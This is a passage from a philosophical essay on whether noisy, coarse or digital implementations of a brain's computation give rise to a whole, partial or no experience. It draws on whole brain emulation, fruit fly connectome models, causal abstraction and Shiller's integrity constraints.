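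The essay proposes that consciousness might depend on which states actually cause which others, not on tendencies that are never triggered. A wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word differ greatly in their actual causal relations, so this view might rule out conscious walls without appealing to counterfactual behaviour. It also handles the bomb well, because the bomb never causes anything.

Probabilistic gates are harder for this view. Suppose both inputs to an AND gate are 1 and it outputs 1. If the gate is 99% reliable, the inputs surely caused the output, and if it is 50% reliable, they didn't. If it is 51% reliable, the inputs raised the chance of a 1 from 49% to 51%, and it is unclear whether they caused the output or it was correct by chance. If there is always a definite answer, a run in which every output happens to be correct is a mixture of real computation and chance, much like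 a run in which some cores malfunction. If causation comes in degrees, the obvious measure is how much the inputs changed the chance of the output, which is again 2*p* − 1. So even a theory about actual causes might lead to fractional experience.

### Whether every brain falls short of one mind

Bostrom assigns one whole mind to a completely deterministic computer. Pruss points out that if imperfect reliability destroyed thought, nothing physical in a quantum universe would think. On Bostrom's scale, nothing physical in such a universe would count as one whole mind.

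For good digital hardware, the shortfall might be too small to matter. If a computer makes one error in 10^18 operations, 2*p* − 1 is only two parts in 10^18 below one. Using the probability that the whole run is error-free again gives strange results. If the computer performs 10^15 operations per second, this measure gives 0.999 of a mind for a run of one second but only 0.03 for a run of an hour.

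Brains could fall much further short of one full mind if neurons are noisier than transistors and their noise counts as unreliability. A simulation of someone's brain on good hardware might then contain more of each pain than the brain does. We could redefine the unit so that a typical human has exactly one mind, but the simulation would still have more than one.

It might be better to treat some of the noise as part of the computation. Not every definition of implementation allows this. Kanai and Ma, for example, state their formal construction for deterministic systems, in which each combination of state and input has exactly one successor. But on Chalmers's definition, a machine with 99% reliable switches perfectly implements a probabilistic automaton. If that automaton is itself sufficient for a toothache, the machine has one whole toothache rather than 0.98 of one.

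This doesn't remove the problem of the series. The random machine also perfectly implements a probabilistic automaton, one in which every value is a coin flip, and presumably that automaton isn't sufficient for any experience. Somewhere between the reliable machine and the random one, the automata stop being sufficient, either suddenly or by degrees. But to work out how much of a toothache there is, we now need to know how much noise the computation behind a toothache can contain, as well as how reliable the hardware is.

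## Measuring how well a noisy, rounded or coarse emulation matches a brain

Anyone who claims that a computer implements 85% of a brain's computation needs a way to calculate that figure. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) defines an emulation as a model that copies a system's internal causal dynamics, whereas a simulation copies only the outward results. Any digital emulation of a brain will differ from the original because it rounds its numbers, leaves out much of the chemistry and has different random noise. Before scoring the match, we have to decide how much detail to compare, under what conditions to test the emulation, and how large a difference to tolerate.

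### Choosing a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's report from a 2007 workshop in Oxford lists eleven levels at which one could model a brain. A level 2 model contains only brain regions and their connections. Level 4 has neurons that fire, level 5 adds their ion channels and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Level 11 includes quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants seemed to think that emulating a brain would require a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, which include the states and locations of protein complexes.

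A coarse level of emulation is good enough only if the system's large-scale behaviour isn't sensitive to finer details, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, a computer's logic operations don't depend on the exact currents in its wires, so one computer can emulate another without modelling its electronics. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Brains might lack it too, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

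Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later criticised its white paper in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He said it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and neglected system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown system behaves. Koene thought the right level of detail depends on this problem. That seems correct, because a brain scan can't show which details affect what the brain does, so we have to find out by testing.

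### Two machines that score five out of eight

The results of a test can depend heavily on its conditions, even for the three-switch machine. Suppose we describe the machine by A and B alone. If A is on and B is off, A will next be off and B on, whatever the state of C. Each of the other three combinations of A and B has two possible next states, depending on C, and we have to pick one. If all eight states of the full machine count equally, the best description without C correctly predicts the next state of A and B in five cases out of eight. The incomplete machine in which A and B read a permanent 0 in place of C achieves this score.

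A recording of the cycle, such as the rotating drum, also reproduces five of the eight transitions. But the two devices get very different results on other tests.

| Test | A and B, with C stuck at 0 | Recording of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All eight transitions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| The five transitions on the cycle | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Long undisturbed run from 001 | right 1 step in 5 | right at every step |
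| Next step after someone sets the switches by hand | 5 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

For the last test, we set the switches to each of the eight states at each of the drum's five positions. The drum moved the switches to its next setting whatever state we chose, and that setting was the correct next state in only 8 of the 40 trials. In five of those, we had set the switches to the state they were already in.

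The recording is perfect until someone disturbs it, while the machine without C handles disturbances better but can't keep the cycle going. Someone who thinks that only the actual sequence of states matters will prefer the recording, while someone who cares about counterfactual behaviour may prefer the incomplete machine, although Chalmers would say that neither device implements the computation. Averaging the four results wouldn't settle which is better, because how much weight to give each test depends on whether counterfactual behaviour matters.

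### Noise, rounding and coarse-graining

If the original system is noisy, we should compare probabilities instead of individual runs. Suppose a switch in the original follows its rule 90% of the time, one copy follows it 95% of the time, and another always follows it. The first copy is off by 5 percentage points and the second by 10, so the copy that always follows the rule is the worse match. We also have to check whether errors occur together. If switches A and B each make an error 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Testing the switches separately would miss this difference. It is unclear how much of a brain's noise an emulation should copy. John Fiala, another workshop participant, counted the randomness of synapses among the things that contribute to the brain's computation.

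Rounding errors are deterministic, so the same calculation gives the same error every time. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, which leaves an error of around one part in 10^7. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the error doubles every 10 milliseconds, it will be as large as the quantity itself after about 23 doublings, or roughly a quarter of a second. At that rate, sixteen digits would extend this to about half a second, and staying close to the original for an hour would require numbers with about 108,000 digits.

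An emulation therefore shouldn't have to follow the same path as the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so requiring the model's states to stay within some tolerance of the original's would probably rule out simulating any brain. But brains work despite containing a lot of noise. A tiny change in temperature could also send the original brain down a different path, and we wouldn't conclude that the person was less conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model's behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the brain could have done.

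This test may be too lenient, because rounding errors may not cancel out as random errors tend to. Suppose a computer stores the strength of a synapse to two decimal places, and a certain experience should increase it by 0.004. Each time, the computer rounds the new value back to the old one. After 100 repetitions, the brain's synapse has gained 0.4 but the emulated one hasn't changed, even though each error might be much smaller than the brain's noise. Adding noise can make a rounded emulation more accurate. Here, rounding up at random 40% of the time would give the right increase on average.

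Coarse-graining treats several states of the original as one. It loses nothing that matters for prediction if the merged states always lead to the same next state in the coarse description. For example, if we merge only 100 and 101, the resulting seven-state machine's current state still determines its next state. Dropping C merges the states in four pairs, and only the merger of 100 and 101 is harmless.

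We could repair the two-switch description by having it store A's previous value. After the first step, C is always the opposite of what A was one step earlier, so the description would make no errors from then on. Leaving out part of a system is less serious if something else in the model carries the same information. Mean-field models of brains represent a population of neurons by its average activity, so they can't recover which individual neurons fired unless the average happens to determine it. These models are still in use, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that large simulations of individual neurons don't replace them.

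### How closely fruit fly models match the fly

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field has no standard criteria for evaluating brain emulations. One difficulty is that researchers can't observe enough of the original brain. As of 2025, nobody had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements such as accurate connections, different cell types and the ability to change with experience, but treat its faithfulness to a particular brain as a separate quantity. They rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten.

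Some of the best evidence comes from fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain using its connectome, a map of which neurons are connected and by how many synapses. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltages of the neurons it connects to. Its neurotransmitter determines the direction of the change, and the number of synapses determines the size. The voltages then drift back towards −52. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. All the neurons follow the same equations, and the strength of a single synapse is the only free parameter.

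The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths. Of the 164 predictions they could test against real flies, 91% were correct.

This score depends on which predictions they tested. In one experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those also caused movement. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused any movement, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. Without this experiment, the overall score falls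 from 91% to 84%.

The model's errors aren't evenly spread either. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron activated by itself has nothing to suppress. This may be why the model missed one inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend their proboscis. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly on circuits that depend on constant background inhibition or on chemical signals outside the synapses, since it includes neither. If an experience depended on one of these mechanisms, a better average score on other circuits wouldn't make up for its absence.

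A computer can run a model almost perfectly while it remains unclear how closely the model matches any particular fly. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted the connectome onto 12 chips designed for networks of spiking neurons, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, wrote a new program for Shiu and colleagues' neuron model that exactly reproduced the spikes of an established simulator. On the original connectome, MN9 fired 66.5 times per second, compared with a published figure of 67.0. On the connectome of another female fly, MN9's response was about half as strong.

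Giving the model a body lets researchers compare more behaviour, but the body can also hide what the brain model lacks. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The company connected Shiu and colleagues' model to a simulated body through a small number of neurons, with mappings chosen by hand. The leg movements came from controllers already trained to imitate real flies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the connectome into the controller itself.

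In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading realistic behaviour can be. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues say that a random network could have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

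Muñoz Arias tried to separate the contribution of the wiring from that of the body, using connectomes of the brain and nerve cord of a male and a female fly. The wiring alone could extend the proboscis in response to sugar and resist a push on a leg, but it couldn't coordinate six legs or keep the fly stable in flight. He also rebuilt the model from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which had navigated by smell when networks with shuffled wiring could not. In the rebuilt version, a hand-written rule did the navigating, and the network gave it only one number.

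Muñoz Arias also shuffled the wiring in several ways to see how much detail each behaviour needed. MN9 still responded to sugar when neurons exchanged connections only with others of the same type, but it fell nearly silent when he kept all the connections but shuffled the numbers of synapses. In the male fly, both kinds of shuffling weakened the leg reflex. So feeding seems to need the right connections between types of neuron, while the reflex also needs the right connections between individual neurons. There may be no single right level of detail for a whole brain, and a level sufficient for feeding might be too coarse for pain.

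### Swapping internal states

Shuffling can show that a behaviour depends on the wiring, but not which computation the wiring performs. A more direct test is to change a network's internal states and see whether the effects match those of corresponding changes in a proposed algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this idea into an account of implementation. In its main example, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. One algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, then checks whether the results agree.

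Suppose a neural network can do the task, and we think a certain group of its units stores the result for the first pair. We give the network two matching pairs, for which the right answer is yes. We then run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, copy the states of those units, and insert them into the original run. If the units do store that result, the network should now answer no. The network's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which it gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

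This score improves on comparing outputs because it tests whether the internal states have the right effects. The rotating drum would do badly on a similar test. But the score still depends on the mapping. Trained networks often spread a value over many units that also carry other information. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could find the algorithm's variables only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe the units' states.

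The definition of causal abstraction also allows mappings far more complicated than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and, for every possible output, have at least one state that would produce it. Since the whole input can be recovered from a layer's state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the values that the algorithm's variables should have.

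Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit in which a mapping can supply a missing step. The circuit compares the first pair of objects and separately calculates the final answer from all four. It doesn't store the result for the second pair, but a mapping can always work that out from the other two results. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. So if we allow mappings of this kind, the circuit can, on their definition, implement the algorithm that compares both pairs.

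In experiments, flexible mappings produced high scores even for networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% on the pairs task with networks whose weights were random. They also tested language models on sentences that require working out who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". With flexible mappings, models with random weights scored 100% on swaps. Mappings limited to rotations and similar changes came close to a perfect score only after the models were trained, and simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on.

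Reporting the complexity of the mapping alongside the score might therefore help. But someone would still have to decide how to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. The theorem also brings back the worry that functionalism reduces to behaviourism, because a network with the right behaviour would implement every algorithm that produces it.

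Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that implementation is this easy, but they require more than implementation from a good explanation. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. A contrived mapping that fits only the old examples doesn't support that prediction. This is a good standard for psychologists and engineers, but it's harder to apply to pain, because Geiger and colleagues say that what counts as a good explanation depends on the interests and background knowledge of the people who use it. Whether a computer is in pain presumably doesn't depend on those things.

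### A lesser degree of one mind, or the whole of another

Even if everyone agreed on the mapping, a score of 91% could mean two things. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows an algorithm on every input except one. By their definition, the network perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception, and doesn't strictly implement the original. Similarly, a coarse emulation of a dental patient's brain might implement the patient's mind to a lesser degree, or fully implement a different, simpler mind. In the first case, there might be less of the patient's toothache, or less reason to count it. In the second, there might be a whole toothache of a cruder kind, or an experience that isn't much like a toothache.

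There might also be no difference in experience at all. Chalmers notes that a brain has functional organisation at many levels, from two interacting hemispheres down to individual neurons and beyond, and thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for his purposes. If experience depends only on that level, an emulation that gets every neuron right has the patient's whole toothache, however much chemistry it leaves out. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes functionalism as a sliding scale, from a coarse end where only behaviour matters to a fine end where a functional copy has to be a physical copy. He thinks people can choose which missing processes matter to whether an upload is really them. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether the emulation has the patient's toothache can't leave the level of detail to personal choice, but none of the scores above shows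 which level is right.

Suppose the emulation leaves out something that matters. One team builds it while trying to copy the patient's brain, and another team happens to write the same program from scratch. The two computers should have the same experiences. It would be odd to say that the copy has a reduced version of the patient's mind while the other computer has a complete mind of its own, since they differ only in what their builders intended. We could instead say that both computers fully implement their own program and partly implement the patient's mind. But they also partly implement the minds of other people with similar brains, and we would need some reason not to count a single ache many times.

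The simplest answer is that each computer has one mind, which resembles the patient's to some extent. On this view, a similarity score measures how closely the computer's experience resembles the patient's toothache, but not how much experience there is.

This answer is less convincing for noise than for coarse-graining. When a gate sometimes fails at random, it can be simpler to describe the system as running the target computation with occasional errors than as running a new computation that includes them. Geiger and colleagues mention simplicity as a possible reason to attribute the original algorithm to a network that doesn't match it perfectly. Another possible reason is that a larger system might treat the mismatches as errors and tend to correct them. A brain emulation with a few faulty memory cells fits the description of a target computation with errors quite well, especially if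 the rest of the emulation compensates for the faulty cells.

The differences between Shiu and colleagues' fly model and a real brain are built into the rules for every neuron, and nothing in the model tends to correct them. If the model has any experience, it seems more natural to say that it fully implements a much simpler mind than that it implements 91% of a fly's. For instance, the model has no internal state that could make it more or less hungry, though hunger changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

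## Whether ordinary digital computers implement a simulated mind fully, partly or not at all

Suppose a team has found the right level of detail, written a program that follows every rule of the dental patient's brain, and run it without errors on an ordinary computer. The program has a simulated neuron for each neuron in the patient's head, but the computer has no separate component for each one. It has billions of identical memory cells and a few processors that update the simulated neurons in turn. As *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* points out, functionalism alone does not imply that a digital computer with the right program could be conscious, although most functionalists think it could. A computationalist also has to show that values in a computer's memory can be parts that act on each other.

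### Three switches in a computer's memory

We can put the three-switch machine into a computer by storing A, B and C in memory cells 1, 2 and 3. To update A, the processor fetches the values of B and C, works out "B and C", and writes the result to cell 1. It then does the same for the other two rules. This goes wrong when the machine starts in state 011. A correctly becomes 1, but the processor then uses this new value of A to update C, so the rule "not A" gives 0 instead of 1. The machine ends up in 110 rather than 111.

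A common solution is to write the new values to a second set of cells, say 4, 5 and 6. At the next step, the program reads from cells 4 to 6 and writes to cells 1 to 3. A pointer, a stored address, records which set is current. Switch A's value is therefore stored in cell 1 at one step and in cell 4 at the next.

*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes how larger programs move values around much more. The operating system gives each program virtual addresses, and two neighbouring virtual addresses may refer to physical cells that are far apart. A function may use different cells each time the program calls it. A list of connection strengths is a string of bits with no markers for where it starts or ends, so the way the program calculates positions in the list determines which simulated neurons the strengths connect. The operating system also regularly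 interrupts the program, saves its state and gives the processor other work.

This creates a problem for Chalmers's requirement that each part have its own region. In the program with two sets of cells, we need to know the pointer as well as the contents of cells 1 and 4 to tell whether A is on, and B and C depend on the same pointer. The regions for A, B and C therefore overlap, so the program doesn't meet the requirement. A program that copies the new values back to cells 1 to 3 after each step does meet it. If someone sets those cells to 101, the next completed step gives 010, and the other seven rows work too. It would be odd if whether a simulated mind had a toothache depended on whether the program included this copying step.

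Chalmers's two-stage definition is meant for such cases. First, the computer implements an automaton with seven parts, the six cells and the pointer, in the ordinary way. A purely mathematical rule then relates this automaton to the three-switch machine. Under this rule, A is on if the current set is the first and cell 1 holds a 1, or if the current set is the second and cell 4 holds a 1.

This remedy is incomplete until we know which mathematical rules to allow. If we allow any rule, one of them can turn the readings of a clock and a dial into switch positions, and the false implementations return. Allowing only rules that follow pointers doesn't solve the problem either. Shiller imagines a wall of frozen brains, one for every possible brain state, and a computer that moves an arrow from each brain to the one that should come next. A smaller version would have eight cards, each showing one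 state of the three switches. We could read off A's value by following the arrow to a card, but no switch would act on another.

Shiller discusses a condition that would exclude the cards, which is that where we look for one part must not depend on the states of the others. The arrow moves according to the switches' states, whereas the computer's pointer alternates regardless of those states. But some ordinary programs also fail this condition. If most values in a list are zero, a program can save memory by storing only the nonzero values and their positions. The location of a neuron's value then depends on how many other neurons are active. Under this condition, changing the storage format could turn a full implementation into none, without changing any simulated neuron's behaviour.

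Sharing a processor is less of a problem for Chalmers, who expects a computer that runs two suitable programs at once to have two minds. He suggests attributing each mind to a pair of a system and an automaton. Shiller (2025) raises a harder case in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. Clusters of graphics processors that run language models often interweave the computations behind many chat responses. Even if one of these computations would produce consciousness in isolation, it is unclear what would happen when the hardware mixes it with others.

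### Shiller's integrity constraints

Shiller thinks it is dangerous to exclude strange systems one at a time, because we may not think of them all. One of his examples, the Number Mapper, stores a whole brain state as a single large number and looks up the next number in a table. We can still find every neuron in it if we define "this neuron is firing" by listing all the numbers that stand for brains in which it fires. Shiller thinks the problem with such systems is that they lack integrity. A real part should be fairly unified apart from its role, but the materials that determine the state of a part in these systems are united only by the role we have given them.

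He regards digital computers as mixed cases, with some features of the Number Mapper or the wall of brains. With neural network programs in mind, he suggests seven constraints that a computer might have to meet.

| Constraint | What it requires | How present computers do |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | We can tell parts apart without tracing how the whole system works | Memory cells look alike, whatever they store |
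| Low material complexity | A short, direct explanation links the hardware to the states of the parts | The explanation runs through pointers, virtual addresses and program code |
| Causal integration | The parts produce their effects themselves | Stored values wait for a processor to read and change them |
| Continuity | A part consists of the same material over time | Its memory cells can change from one run or function call to the next |
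| Robustness | Small physical changes don't alter the states of the parts | One wrong bit in the program can make it fail |
| Order | The hardware represents states in a systematic way | Mildly disordered |
| Attachment | It is settled which material makes up a part while the part is active | Fails if the system assigns processors only as it needs them |

According to Shiller, present computers do badly on the first five, although the disorder is mild and the problem with attachment arises in a hypothetical arrangement of several processors. The usual format for decimal numbers illustrates the disorder. In single precision, the largest number below 1 differs from 1 by only about 0.00000006, but 24 of its 32 bits are different. Two simulated neurons with almost the same activity can therefore be stored as very different patterns of bits.

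The contrast with brains is not always sharp. Shiller says that making a single neuron fire generally has no significant effect on behaviour, but it can sometimes influence an animal's decisions. Causal integration also seems to be a matter of degree. In a physical three-switch machine, B and C turn A on directly, while in the computer their cells affect A only through the processor. Still, if B's cell had held a 0, the processor would have received a different signal and A would have stayed off, so B's cell is one of the causes of A turning on.

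Shiller supports the continuity and causal integration constraints with the example of a brain transducer. This machine takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it, and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached next. It then repeats the process with the new brain. Shiller's intuition is that the series of brains would not be conscious, and he asks only that we find this plausible. The program with two sets of memory cells similarly reads one set of values and builds the next set somewhere else. But the transducer violates both constraints, so we can't tell from it which violation matters. In the program, copying the values back to fixed cells would restore continuity without making the cells any more active.

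A reader of Shiller's summary of the project replied that all his strange systems seemed conscious. Shiller answered with a grid of mirrors that reflect one another, so that each cell eventually shows the history of the whole grid. With a suitable mapping, the grid matches a brain for much the same reason that Chalmers's copying system matches the three switches. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts that the mirror grid is conscious should probably accept that everything is. The grid is a good reason to want some constraint, but it is so unlike a computer that it is little help in deciding whether the constraint should exclude computers.

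Engineers could make a computer meet Shiller's constraints better by reserving fixed memory cells for each simulated neuron, or by using chips that store connection strengths where they are used, like those that ran the fly connectome. They could also deliberately make a computer meet the constraints less well. Shiller suggests encrypting only the parts of a brain simulation that process pain, which might make it less likely to feel pain. The simulation would still report pain, because the encryption wouldn't affect what the program does, so no behavioural test could show whether the encryption had worked. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes objections to computationalism that leave digital consciousness possible from practical challenges to digital consciousness. Shiller's constraints seem to belong with the practical challenges, since different hardware could meet them.

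Suppose our computer has fixed addresses but passive memory, so that it meets some of the constraints and not others. Shiller notes that the naturalness of a part or state comes in degrees, and that functionalism may therefore have to allow vague cases of consciousness. On that view, the computer might be a borderline case. But most of his conclusions are about probability. He thinks the constraints should lower our confidence that present computers could be conscious, because any of them might be correct. A computer that meets more of them is then more likely to have a toothache, but the argument doesn't imply that it has a larger fraction of one.

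### Does a laptop compute?

Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, accept that conventional computers fail three of the constraints: material complexity, causal integration and continuity. They deny that anything about consciousness follows from this. If the constraints applied to all computation, laptops wouldn't compute, but a theory of implementation has to count laptops as computing because they are among the clearest examples of computers. Dung and Kersten consider it ad hoc to apply the constraints only to the computations behind consciousness, like saying that the parts of a house make up the house in one way if they are wooden and in another if they are concrete.

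In their view, Shiller mixes intuitions about implementation with intuitions about consciousness. Putnam's rock shows that we need some limits on implementation, but fairly weak limits are enough to exclude the rock. The sense that the brain transducer feels nothing is about consciousness, so someone who trusts it should conclude that computation is not enough for consciousness, rather than deny that the transducer implements the computation.

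Dung and Kersten's point about laptops is convincing, but the charge that a special standard would be ad hoc is weaker. Engineers' purposes can settle what a chip computes but not whether it is in pain, so a theory of pain may need a stricter notion of implementation than computer science does. Part of the dispute is verbal. Shiller can call his position a stricter kind of functionalism, and Dung and Kersten can call it giving up computationalism. Under either label, if his constraints are correct, a computer that runs the patient's program only in the engineer's sense does not feel a toothache.

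Dung and Kersten prefer a mechanistic account like Piccinini's, with two weaker constraints. The hardware must be able to vary in the ways the computation requires, just as a transistor with two stable states can represent 0 and 1. The system must also have several levels of organisation, so that the activities of its components explain what it computes. Laptops meet both constraints. A component must still have effects, but it can have them with outside help, as a book has effects through its readers. Dung and Kersten think this explains why Shiller's constraints are attractive even though they are false.

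They also hold that a theory of implementation must settle whether a system computes, so for them a computer with moving addresses is neither a borderline case nor a lesser one. But their constraints don't show that it performs the same computation as the patient's brain. They quote Piccinini's view that a simulation represents the brain's computations without reproducing them, and a laptop could meet both constraints even if he were right.

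Kanai and Ma propose that a system intrinsically realises a computation only if the physical states we group together are also grouped by the system itself, in a way that affects its behaviour. The prime-testing scale fails this test because nothing in it responds to positions 17 and 19 in the same way. Encrypted memory seems to pass, because although many different bit patterns can mean "A is on", they all have the same effect on B and C once the processor has decrypted them. The test therefore excludes the scale without making a toothache depend on whether the memory looks orderly.

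Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify a relevant structure that it lacks, but they don't claim that present computers have all the structure that matters. Integrated information theory implies that a simulation can lack such a structure, because on this theory consciousness depends on how far a system's parts jointly constrain its own past and future states. According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that an ordinary computer can perfectly simulate another system of logic gates and still, on this theory, not have the same experience. The computer would then not be an instance of the patient's mind, however well it implemented the program. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suspects that conscious artefacts may have to be closer to living things than conventional digital computation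 allows. Dung and Kersten's dilemma applies to neither view, because neither treats computation as sufficient for consciousness.

### Three choices and a trilemma

So far, we have assumed that we know which object is the computer and which of its features matter. Percy (2024) argues in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* that we have to make three choices before we can say which algorithm a physical system runs, and that physics doesn't determine any of them.

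We first have to draw a boundary around the system, which Percy calls environment delineation. Suppose a laptop displays a maths problem, and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user. For the user, the algorithm runs from the keyboard to the robot's voice, though someone else might count two algorithms in two machines. We then choose which features are inputs and outputs (mechanism designation). The hour hand of a grandfather clock divides half a day into 12 equal parts as it passes the numbers, but the overlaps of the two hands divide it into 11. Finally, we interpret the values (meaning assignment). The output 100 is four in binary and a hundred in decimal.

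The choice of what the states mean is the least troubling. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* discusses a 2026 argument by Lerchner that the same changing voltage could be Beethoven's Fifth or a series of stock prices, depending on who interprets it. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a conscious interpreter. Ma and Kanai reply that once we specify a transistor's voltage ranges, the device itself determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate. Percy agrees that theories based on causal structure can accommodate arbitrary meanings, though theories that require the states to represent something may not.

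The choice of inputs and outputs also seems manageable. Percy describes a circuit with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 if both are. The circuit is an "exclusive or" gate if we look at only the first output, an "and" gate if we look at only the second, and an adder of two one-digit binary numbers if we look at both. It does all three, so we don't have to choose. This would fill the world with minds only if very simple algorithms were enough for a mind. Percy adds that a huge number of possible arrangements doesn't guarantee a huge number of complex mechanisms. For example, a billion grains of sand can form countless patterns but can't easily form linked logic gates.

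It is harder to decide where to draw the boundary of the simulated mind. If we include only the memory cells that hold the patient's simulation, nothing in the system updates them. If we add the processor, the system runs the simulation. It still does if we add the operating system, the power supply and the room. Percy makes the same point about a person interacting with a river, and worries that every such combination could count as another mind. One can answer that a room containing someone with a toothache doesn't itself have a toothache, but this doesn't tell us whether the processor, which also runs other programs, is part of the patient.

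Percy argues that attempts to fix the boundary force computationalists to weaken at least one of three attractive claims: the algorithm makes a causal difference, it can run on any suitable material, and only a modest share of physical systems are conscious. If we allow every boundary, far too many systems are conscious. If we use a physical boundary such as quantum entanglement, the material matters, because a computer that simulates entanglement needn't contain any entanglement itself. Integrated information theory selects the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems, but having the highest score adds nothing to what the parts already do. Shiller's constraints would also make the material matter more, but only slightly, since suitably designed silicon chips could meet them.

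Unlike some critics, Percy doesn't think this refutes computationalism. Someone could still specify an algorithm complex enough to be rare, then investigate which physical systems run it. But Percy points out that if consciousness increases gradually with complexity, some dim consciousness will be present almost everywhere. For consciousness to be rare, there would have to be something like a phase transition, as when water freezes, and nobody has said what that transition would be. If there were one, a computer that met only some of the conditions for a mind would have either a full mind or none. Percy ends by asking whether giving up the claim that few systems are conscious would be so harmful, and recommends to computationalists a view on which minds exist almost everywhere.

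A gradual scale need not make nearly everything conscious, though. The measure 2*p* − 1 falls smoothly as gates become less reliable, but it is exactly zero when their inputs make no difference. A computer could therefore be a lesser case of consciousness without every rock being one too. Such a zero is harder to find for Shiller's constraints. Another layer of software could always make a neuron's link to the memory cells that store its value more indirect, and no particular number of layers seems enough to eliminate a toothache.

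## Sharp threshold, indeterminacy or fraction: what partial implementation does to experience

Suppose a computer simulates the dental patient on gates that each have an 80% chance of giving the right output, and by luck they all do so for as long as the toothache lasts. On the measure 2*p* − 1, where *p* is that chance, each gate scores 0.6. There are other formulas, but we can accept this one for now and take 0.6 as the computer's degree of implementation. We still have to decide how a degree of 0.6 affects the toothache.

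There might be a sharp threshold, so that the patient has the whole toothache if 0.6 reaches it and none of it otherwise. There might be no fact about whether the toothache occurs. The patient might have 0.6 of a toothache, which would feel just like a whole one. Or the patient might have an experience with less content, such as the ache without the sound of the drill.

To see how these verdicts differ, imagine a hundred such computers, all going through the same lucky run.

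| Verdict | What the hundred computers contain |
|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | A hundred toothaches, or none |
| No fact of the matter | No fact about whether there are a hundred toothaches or none |
| Fractional quantity | As much toothache as sixty ordinary patients have, 0.6 in each computer |
| Less content | A hundred whole experiences, each without some of the original content |

Someone who believes in a threshold but doesn't know where it is might say that there is a 60% chance of a toothache. The 60% describes the person's knowledge, and finding the threshold would change it to 0% or 100%. Because the hundred computers are all alike, either all of them have toothaches or none do, whereas if a hundred people each had an independent 60% chance of a toothache, about sixty would have one. If there is no fact of the matter about whether a toothache occurs, even someone who knew everything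 about the gates and about consciousness couldn't answer yes or no. If there is 0.6 of a toothache, the pain definitely occurs, but in a smaller quantity than in a whole one.

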